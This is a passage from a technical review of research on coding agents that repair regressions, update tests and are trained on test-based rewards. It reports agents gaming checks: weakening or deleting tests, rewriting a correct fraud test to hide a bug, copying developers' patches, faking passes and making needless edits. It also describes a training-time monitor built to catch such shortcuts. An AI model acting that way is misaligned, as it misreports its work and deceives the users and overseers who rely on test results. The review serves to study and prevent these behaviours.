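With exact lines, history raised the number of repairs by 64% for the weakest model but by only 4% for DeepSeek, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. On 501 Python bugs, the relative gains were 36% for Devstral, 32% for Qwen and 1% for DeepSeek. A stronger model can apparently work out more from the current code alone.

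Most of the benefit disappeared when the faulty lines were estimated. On the two sets of bugs together, only Qwen's gain on Java remained significant. Only about 30% of bugs had a line from the developers' fix among the top ten estimates, and running `git blame` on the wrong line returns an unrelated commit. An agent that has found the change by bisection and confirmed it with a counterfactual test avoids this problem because it doesn't have to guess the faulty line.

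Shi, Li and colleagues report a much larger gain for a "hybrid", which solved 684 of the 854 Java bugs with DeepSeek, compared with 522 for the plain agent, which had no history. But a bug counts as solved by the hybrid if any of three runs with different historical information solves it, so a fairer comparison would give the plain agent three attempts as well. When the agent was given the commit's diff, it solved 109 bugs that the plain agent missed but failed on 86 that the plain agent solved. Some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

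*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait et al., 2025) describes a production system at Meta that tries to bisect each test failure to find the responsible change, then passes the result to a repair agent. The agent solved 42.3% of a benchmark of 123 failures, and over three months of real use, engineers merged 25.5% of its fixes. The benchmark includes only failures that people had fixed without editing a test, so it can't measure whether the agent recognizes when a failure calls for changing the test instead of the code.

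### When the change was intended

Shang and colleagues test that kind of work in TEBench, a benchmark of 314 real commits from ten Java projects. The agent receives the code from after each commit and the tests from before it. It must find and update the tests that no longer fit and add any that are missing. The instructions state that the code is up to date and forbid changing it, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the code or the tests are wrong.

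Even so, seven combinations of agents and models had similar difficulty choosing the right tests, with F1 scores from 45.7% to 49.4%. The average was about 60% for tests that the commit had broken, 53% for missing tests and 36% for stale tests that still pass. The agents found 42% of the stale tests that the developers had updated.

These scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat, because any edit the developers hadn't made counted as a mistake, even a sensible one. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, are also no longer the newest. But the agents did tend to edit too much. When the developers had changed a single test, the agents changed an average of 3.6.

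An agent that updates only failing tests misses stale tests that still pass. On the jsoup layout change described earlier, OpenAI's Codex CLI first ran one group of tests and fixed the only failure. It then ran the whole suite and fixed two more failures in another part of the project. It stopped once everything passed and its tests covered enough of the changed code. It never updated `unwrap()`, a test that removes line breaks before comparing the output. Claude Code and OpenCode missed the same test.

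More test runs wouldn't have helped, and neither would measuring coverage, which the instructions recommended. Coverage records which lines a test executes, and a test like `unwrap()` can execute every changed line without checking the part of the output that the change affects.

Finding stale tests seems harder than fixing them. On tasks where the only problem was stale tests, the agents' edits scored 78.4% on a measure that combines whether the tests run, what they cover and how closely they match the developers' version. The corresponding score for broken tests was 84.2%.

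A simple search for tests that call the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, more than any agent did. But it also produced over 39,000 false positives across the benchmark, and only 2% of the tests it listed needed any work. An agent could narrow the list by also running the tests on the old code. A test meant to check the new layout should fail on the old code. `unwrap()` passes on both versions, so it can't detect the difference. Most tests on the list will pass on both versions because they check behaviour that didn't change, so the agent still has to read the tests that concern the new behaviour.

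### Finding evidence of intent

Before an agent updates a failing check, it needs evidence that people wanted the new behaviour. *Testora* (2025) looks for this evidence in pull requests. It compares a difference in behaviour with the pull request's title, description, commit messages and developer discussion, and labels the difference "unintended" if it conflicts with them and "intended" otherwise. This default is risky for an agent about to rewrite a test, because a side effect that the pull request doesn't mention would count as intended.

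*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also addresses what should stay the same. Its system, ORION, uses a language model to list the behaviours a pull request should change and those it should preserve. ORION then generates tests for both lists and runs them on the old and new code.

One example comes from yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos. A developer wanted it to recognize dead links to Vimeo videos and try another source. The new check passed each link to a function that couldn't read links in that format, so it rejected working links as well. Tests of dead links alone would have missed this. ORION's second list included the requirement that working links still download, and the test for it passed on the old code and failed on the new code.

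On 154 pull requests, half of which had caused a regression, ORION's F1 score for detecting regressions was 0.61, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.52. Both scores are below the 0.67 that a program would get by calling every pull request a regression, though such a program would be useless in ordinary use, where most pull requests are harmless. Fu and colleagues also ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests and report nine reproducible bug candidates, eight of which the maintainers confirmed. This result doesn't show how many regressions ORION missed.

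Past experience is a poor substitute for evidence about the current change. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent repaired ten stale tests and saved a note to update the test whenever a certain kind of function changes. Claude Sonnet 5 then faced a failing test that was correct. Someone had changed a fraud check so that it flagged a transaction only if all the warning signals were present, instead of any one of them, and the agent didn't have permission to edit that code. It hid the fault in none of 12 runs without a note and in all 12 runs with one. In the published examples, the agent without a note left the test failing and reported the bug, while the agent with a note rewrote the test so that a transaction with a single fraud signal should not be flagged.

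### A decision procedure

An agent can combine these findings in a procedure that starts from the failure, the change that caused it and the evidence of what that change was meant to do. That evidence can come from the change's description, a linked issue, the documentation or the developers' discussion.

1. Find out what the change was for. If nothing explains it, or if the sources disagree about the behaviour that the check tests, *ask*.
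2. If the purpose requires the behaviour that the check rejects, *update the check*. Then look for other tests of the same behaviour that still pass.
3. Otherwise, leave the check as it is. If no test covers the purpose of the change, write one that passes on the current code.
4. If nobody needs the change any more, or if the idea behind it was wrong, *revert* it.
5. If undoing only part of the change makes both tests pass, do a *partial revert*.
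6. If not, write a *forward repair*, which is new code that makes both tests pass. The fault may be in a function that the change didn't touch.
7. If no repair can satisfy both tests, *ask*.

If the failure is causing damage, the agent can propose a temporary revert and then continue with the procedure. Zeller similarly restored the old wording in his debugger until his other program could read the new wording.

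The third step guards against the mistake in Zip4j. A test that opens an archive with the original problem would have failed after GPT-4o's revert. A refactoring usually adds no new behaviour to test, so the agent has to rely on the existing tests and a comparison of the code.

The table applies the procedure to examples from the studies.

| Example | What the evidence indicates | Decision |
|---|---|---|
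| Generated JavaScript sums (Ho and colleagues) | The change consists of a grouping that gives wrong results. | Revert |
| Missing link information in Checkmk (Shi, Zeng and colleagues) | The refactoring is useful, but one replaced value is wrong. | Partial revert |
| Vimeo links in yt-dlp (Fu and colleagues) | Dead links need a check, and working links must still download. | Forward repair |
| Layout in jsoup (Shang and colleagues) | The commit message asks for the new layout. | Update the check |
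| Fraud signals (*The Memory Trap*) | The test contradicts the new code, and the agent may not edit that code. | Ask |

The decisions for the JavaScript sums, Checkmk and jsoup match what the developers did. This is a weak test, because the answers were known in advance and the examples are fairly clear. None of these studies measured whether agents make better decisions when they follow such a procedure.

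The symbolic links in Commons IO are a harder case. The commit was meant to change how `copyFile` treats links, so an agent that read only the commit message would update the failing test. But existing programs relied on the old behaviour, and their users' complaints would be evidence against the change. Under the first step, an agent with both pieces of evidence should ask. The developers chose a partial revert, but they could also have kept the new behaviour and announced it as a breaking change. User interface tests often raise the same problem, because their correctness depends on what the business wants. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), agents that had no way to know this sometimes got a passing run by weakening or deleting such tests.

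## Writing the task and the reward

Whether an agent reverts a change, repairs it or updates the check also depends on the task's success criteria. Most benchmarks for coding agents combine an absolute objective, that every fail-to-pass test must pass, with a regression-relative one, that every pass-to-pass test must still pass.

### The combined rule

Let $T_F$ be the fail-to-pass tests and $T_P$ the pass-to-pass tests. Written as a constrained objective, the rule is

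$$\max_S \ |\{t \in T_F : t \text{ passes on } S\}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \text{ passes on } S \text{ for every } t \in T_P$$

The constraint is $R(S,B) = 0$, applied only to the tests in $T_P$. SWE-bench counts a task as resolved if the agent's code meets the constraint and passes every test in $T_F$.

Without the absolute part, an agent could get a perfect score by editing nothing, or by starting on the requested feature, breaking an old test and then deleting everything it had built. The fail-to-pass tests rule out both solutions because each ends with the baseline code, where those tests fail.

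Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, turned the rule into a reward for training. If $N_F$ is the number of tests in $T_F$, an attempt that ends in state $S$ earns

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{|\{t \in T_F : t \text{ passes on } S\}|}{N_F} & \text{if every test in } T_P \text{ passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a task has 12 tests of the requested behaviour and 100 tests of existing behaviour. The table compares this reward with SWE-bench's verdict and with a reward of 1 for any attempt that causes no regression.

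| What the agent submits | No-regression reward | SWE-bench verdict | Mehta and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a feature it has deleted again | 1 | Not resolved | 0 |
| Code that passes 3 of the 12 new tests and breaks nothing | 1 | Not resolved | 0.25 |
| Code that passes all 12 and breaks one old test | 0 | Not resolved | 0 |
| Code that passes all 12 and breaks nothing | 1 | Resolved | 1 |

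Mehta and colleagues set the reward to zero after any regression to avoid the "exchange rate" between new and existing behaviour that a weighted sum would create. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, suggest scoring agents by their resolution rate minus a multiple of their regression rate. If a trainer applied a similar formula to single attempts, with a multiple of two, passing three more of the 12 new tests would add 0.25 to the reward and breaking five of the 100 old ones would subtract only 0.10, so the agent would learn to accept those regressions in exchange for the new passes.

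The strict version also has the drawback of giving zero to an attempt that builds the whole feature but breaks one old test, the same score it gives to an attempt that breaks all 100 or to no attempt at all. Most developers would much rather receive the first, since it may need only a small correction.

Neither version reliably prevents reverts when the task is to repair a failure that a colleague's change caused. A revert usually meets both parts of the rule unless the tests also cover the purpose of the change. Maddila and colleagues saw this problem with Meta's repair agent. Engineers complained that it had reverted the change or edited the program when the right fix was to update the test. Meta then let the agent edit some test files to see whether engineers would accept more of its fixes.

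### What the combined rule misses

The rule works well only if its two lists contain the right tests. Benchmark builders have an advantage in choosing them because they can run the tests on the developers' own fix. A test for behaviour that the fix deliberately removed fails on the fixed code, so it never enters $T_P$. On a live project nobody has the fix yet, so a rule that protects every test that passes today will also protect outdated ones.

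*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had patched Django. The only test still failing checked the old behaviour that the issue asked to remove. The agent recognized that it could either update the test, which was the correct choice, or redesign its patch to keep the old behaviour. Instead, it kept rerunning the same tests without changing the patch. A task description can prevent this kind of stall by naming the behaviour that should change.

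The list of protected tests can also be too short. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited along with their fix, so a patch can break another part of the project and still count as resolving the issue. Wu and colleagues discuss an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, in which 68 (7.8%) failed when the auditors ran all the developers' tests.

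The same audit generated new tests and found that 260 of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input, which doesn't make them wrong. When people inspected 77 of these patches, they judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. More tests can therefore make a grader unfair as well as stricter. In another project that Wu and colleagues cover, researchers strengthened the tests for 500 SWE-bench tasks and then found that the new tests for 53 of them depended on details of the developers' solution.

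A fail-to-pass label can also be misleading when the tests never ran on the old code. *SWE-Factory* (2025) gives an example in which a test file imports a function that only exists after the developers' fix. On the old code, the test runner crashes before it runs any tests. After the fix, all 21 tests pass. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* counts errors as failures, so it would label all 21 tests fail-to-pass, even if most of them check behaviour that already worked. A correct patch that gives the new function a different name would fail all 21. The task writer should either state the required name or reject tests that never ran on the old code.

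### Rewards during training

Training makes these weaknesses more serious, because a model that attempts thousands of tasks has many chances to find them. It also raises the question of how much credit to give for unfinished work. Mehta and colleagues had their model attempt each task eight times and compared the rewards within the group. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. With a plain pass/fail reward and a success probability $q$ per attempt, the chance of this is

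$$q^8 + (1-q)^8$$

which is 43% for $q = 0.1$ and 66% for $q = 0.05$. Partial credit lets the trainer rank failed attempts, so hard tasks are wasted less often.

The benefit of partial credit may mostly be faster learning. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared it with a pass/fail reward and found that it helped early in training but didn't raise final performance. The model ended up solving nearly the same tasks under both rewards.

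Partial credit can also bring back the do-nothing solution. The training rules in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) give full reward only when all tests of both types pass, but give a failed attempt some credit for any subset that passes. An agent that edits nothing passes all the pass-to-pass tests, so the partial-credit rule on its own would reward it. Mehta and colleagues avoid the problem by giving partial credit only for the requested behaviour.

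After training on 1,700 tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, had a higher success rate on all six benchmarks tested. Its rate rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects. The result shows that a model can learn from this reward, but not that the penalty for regressions caused the gains. No version was trained without the penalty for comparison, and 700 of the tasks had no pass-to-pass tests. On DeepSWE, 84% of the original model's failed attempts broke none of the protected tests. Most of its failures were therefore incomplete features, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour.

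A reward based on tests also depends only on the final code, so an agent gets the same reward whether it worked out the solution or copied it. In 4.3% of the training attempts that the Qwen Team reviewed for *The Verification Horizon*, the model retrieved an existing solution, such as the original developers' patch. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Of the seven kinds of suspicious behaviour in the review, this one had by far the strongest positive link with success.

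The Qwen Team responded with a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including its commands, network access and edits, and reduces the reward when it finds a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examines a sample of new attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. This monitoring led to the large drop in hacked solutions described earlier. In the run without it, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of honest solutions fell sharply.

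The team also had a language model judge whether each task's description was clear and whether its tests matched the description. Badly specified tasks were far more common among those the model in training never solved than among those it solved often. A trainer who assumes that unsolved tasks are just hard may therefore use a lot of computation on tasks that no honest agent could pass.

Some defences against copying also limit how agents can learn to diagnose failures. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), agents read the project's git history for hints in 4.6% to 20.5% of attempts before the developers began reducing the history to a single commit while the agent works. That hides the future fix, but it also removes every earlier version, so an agent can't learn to bisect or to look up what a recent commit changed. The Qwen Team removes only the commits made after the task's starting point, which hides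 the fix but keeps the older history.

### When nothing needs fixing

Training tasks nearly always require a change to the code, but real bug reports are sometimes out of date. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that tests how agents respond to outdated reports. For each of 200 SWE-bench tasks, agents receive the original bug report and code that already includes the developers' fix. The right response is to leave the program alone, so any edit counts as a failure unless it only adds tests, comments or documentation.

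Five recent models made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. The combined rule wouldn't have caught this, because on code that is already fixed, an agent that adds a redundant safety check passes every test, just as an agent that edits nothing does.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The *issue* prompt contained only the bug report. The *edit* prompt asked the agent to edit the code to address the report. The *reproduce* prompt told the agent to reproduce the problem before fixing it. The *abstain or fix* prompt also told the agent to reproduce the problem first, but to report the result and make no changes if the problem was no longer there. The table shows how often each model correctly left the program alone. In the last two columns, the agents had no git history and had to install the project's software themselves before they could run tests.

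| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Sonnet, no history or set-up | GPT-5.4 mini, no history or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 65.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Edit | 56.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% |
| Reproduce | 65.5% | 47.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 85.0% |

GPT-5.4 mini did worse when told to reproduce the problem, and scored 28 points higher when told that making no change was acceptable. Sonnet's runs help explain the difference. In 79.5% of runs with the reproduce prompt and 81.0% with the abstain-or-fix prompt, Sonnet identified the bug as already fixed. But it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs with the reproduce prompt, compared with 80.5% with the abstain-or-fix prompt. Better diagnosis can't account for that gap. With the reproduce prompt, Sonnet often identified the bug as already fixed but edited the code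 anyway.

These percentages are based on a language model's labels for the runs, which had 80.5% precision and 75.0% recall against human labels. The success rates in the table don't depend on those labels. More reasoning effort made no significant difference to GPT-5.4 mini, and the abstain or fix prompt didn't reduce either model's success on ordinary bugs.

Comparing the code with its earlier versions still seems to help. Under the issue prompt, Sonnet looked at the git history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly made no change, but in only 31.4% of those where it edited. Removing the history and the working environment lowered the rate of correct abstention by 15 points for Sonnet and 8 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues removed both at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from losing the history and how much from the extra trouble of running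 tests.

ETH SRI, the research group behind the benchmark, also describes a test on a different set of 235 tasks. On these, GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change in 24% of cases by default, 30% when told to reproduce the problem, and 77% when it also had permission to abstain. Permission had a large effect in both samples, but telling the model to reproduce the problem did harm only in the first. In 135 of the 235 tasks, the bug report named the commit where someone had seen the bug. An agent could have found the fix by comparing that commit with the current code, but most never did.

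Giving an agent permission to do nothing raises the risk that it will leave partly fixed code unfinished. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues started the agents from an incorrect patch written by a weaker model, so every task needed an edit. With the issue prompt, Sonnet edited the program in 29.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in about 23%. With the abstain or fix prompt, the rates fell to 18.7% and 6.4%.

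Actual repairs fell less than these rates suggest. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 5.3% of the partly fixed tasks with the issue prompt and 2.9% with the abstain or fix prompt, a difference within the margin of error. Without the misleading partial fix, it fixed 24.4% of the same tasks, so the partial fix reduced repairs much more than the choice of prompt did. The agents probably reproduced the example in the bug report, saw it work and stopped, although other cases were still broken. A prompt could tell them to check every stated requirement before deciding the work is done, but Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test this.

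### Telling the agent which tests are at risk

An instruction to avoid regressions is easier to follow if the agent knows which tests its edit could break. Alonso and colleagues built a tool for this, also called TDAD. It analyses which functions call or import each other, links tests to the code they use, and writes the resulting map to a text file. After an edit, the agent looks up the changed files in the map, runs the tests listed there and fixes any failures.

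They tried three set-ups on 100 SWE-bench tasks with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that can run on a home computer. The first used the default prompt, which had no special instructions about tests. The second gave the agent general instructions to write tests before the code. The third combined test-first instructions with the map.

| | Default | Test-first | Test-first with map |
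|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Tests broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Tasks with no patch submitted | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |

The share of broken tests fell by 70% with the map and rose by more than half with general instructions alone. But the share of patches that broke something didn't fall, so the improvement came from avoiding a few patches that broke many tests. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with especially severe damage. On one, the default agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the map broke 12. Without those five tasks, the totals are 156 broken tests for the default prompt, 112 for test-first instructions and 143 with the map.

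Leaving out the worst cases shows how much the headline figures depend on a handful of tasks, though it isn't a fair way to judge a tool meant to prevent such cases. In four of the five, the agent with the map submitted no patch. Alonso and colleagues exclude empty patches from the regression rate, so some of the measured improvement comes from a version of the do-nothing solution. They regard submitting no patch as sensible caution, and it may be, since the number of resolved issues fell by only two.

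A second trial used another small model on 25 tasks. The model resolved eight issues with the map and six without it, and broke no tests in either set-up. Alonso and colleagues report no significance tests for either trial. They suspect that long instructions hurt small models in particular, by taking up space that the model needs for the code. A larger model might not have the same trouble with test-first instructions.

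### Undoing actions that make things worse

A coding agent can throw away a bad patch before anyone uses it, but an agent that repairs a live system changes the system as it works. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply a no-regression rule to cloud services. Their system measures how bad a failure is with a severity score

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service guarantees, $L$ the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

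The agent works in batches of up to 20 commands. STRATUS records the state of the system before each batch and compares the severity scores from before and after. If the severity hasn't increased, the changes stay. Otherwise, STRATUS undoes the whole batch and the agent can try something else. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18, then lowers it to 9, so the changes stay. Checking after every command would have stopped this repair halfway. In another example, installing a faulty version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the earlier state.

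The baseline moves after each batch, but the severity can never rise above its starting value. This keeps damage from building up unnoticed, as it can when tests that a coding agent broke later count as pre-existing failures. The guarantee holds only if nothing else changes the system at the same time and every action can be undone exactly. STRATUS therefore blocks irreversible actions or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

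An agent that does nothing never breaks this rule either, so STRATUS also needs an absolute condition for when the work is finished: the alert must be gone, user requests must succeed and all components must be healthy. Its no-regression rule is also weaker than the one for pass-to-pass tests, because it compares totals. If all weights are equal, an action that clears three alerts and disables one healthy machine lowers the severity, so STRATUS keeps the action. The absolute score $A(S)$ has the same weakness.

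Chen and colleagues tested the undo mechanism on 13 simulated failures with GPT-4o. The full system resolved nine. The agent resolved three when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, and two when it had only one attempt. The sample is tiny, but the difference is large, and it makes sense that a second attempt goes better from the original state than from a system the first attempt has damaged further.

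Results were more mixed in *SREGym*, a later benchmark by an overlapping team (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which ran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90 problems. STRATUS resolved 78.5% of failures, slightly more than Claude Code with the same model (75.6%), and Clark and colleagues credit its ability to undo and retry. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code was nearly unchanged at 76.3%. They don't isolate the reason. One possibility is that an unrelated alert appears just after a good repair, raises the severity and causes STRATUS to undo the repair.

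SREGym required agents to submit a diagnosis before their repair, so its results show how far success depends on finding the cause. Without the added disturbances, STRATUS with Sonnet resolved 89% of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 62% of those it had diagnosed wrongly, though it made about twice as many attempts after a wrong diagnosis. If failed actions are easy to undo, an agent can sometimes reach a working state by trial and error, but it may not have removed the fault. Clark and colleagues note that in an older benchmark, a script that only restarts programs over and over could "solve" eight of 18 problems by clearing the alert.

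### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to randomly assign agents to "find what changed" or "make it pass" and compare the results. The closest studies each vary something else. Gloaguen and colleagues varied whether agents had to reproduce a problem and whether they could decline to edit. ImpossibleBench varied how much priority its prompts gave the tests over the written description. Ho and colleagues gave models the responsible change, so they never had to look for it.

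In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent eight different introductions on how to solve the problem. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 305 of 500 SWE-bench issues. This shows that different approaches solve different problems, but a user who has to pick one attempt won't reach 305. Even an instruction to find the root cause would be a poor substitute for "find what changed", because an agent can look for a root cause in the current code without considering an earlier version.

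Mohsin and colleagues also use a baseline directly. After the agent writes a patch and a test meant to reproduce the bug, the system runs the test with and without the patch. A test that passes both times earns no credit, since it can't show that the patch did anything. A search based on this check resolved 52.8% of the issues, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts, and used about half as many steps. They also changed how the agent chose where to edit, so the check may account for only part of the improvement. The check would be useful on FixedBench-style tasks, where a test of the reported bug passes with or without a needless patch.

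A proper experiment would need to separately vary how agents diagnose the failure and what counts as success. Half of the agents would compare the failing code with a known-good version, and the other half would work from the current code alone. In each half, some agents would only have to make the failing test pass, while others would also have to preserve everything that worked. The researchers would need real regressions, hidden tests that check whether the change that caused the failure still does what it was meant to do, and a count of reverts, tampered tests and unfinished work. Otherwise, an agent could do well by undoing the change.

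### A proposed instruction

The following instruction is a proposal based on the evidence so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

> Make the program do what the request describes, and keep all other behaviour as it is. Before you edit, run the tests on the untouched code and save the results. Check every requirement in the request, not just its example. If the program already meets them all, report that and change nothing, which counts as success. If a test passed before and fails now, find out which change caused it and repair the code without undoing requested work. Update a test only if the request clearly requires behaviour that the test rejects, and quote the relevant sentence. Do not skip tests or write special cases for them. Leave unrelated old failures alone, and list them with the command that reproduces them. If the request and the tests conflict and you can't tell which is right,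 stop and explain, which is also an acceptable result.

FixedBench gives the most direct support for the permission to change nothing. The last line is based on the ImpossibleBench experiments, in which agents faked far fewer passes when they could hand a contradictory task to a human. The ban on special cases is close to the sentence that nearly eliminated them in Ghosh's small trial. Three other parts most need testing. The instruction to check every requirement is meant to prevent agents from stopping at a partial fix, and the baseline run and the search for the responsible change rest on the arguments and indirect evidence for regression-relative diagnosis.

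In addition to the instruction, a project can provide a list of the tests that cover each file, as in TDAD, and a grader that keeps its own copy of the tests and the baseline. If the grader finds a failure, it should name the failing tests and allow another attempt, since even a message saying only that something was wrong helped agents on BOBA-Bench.
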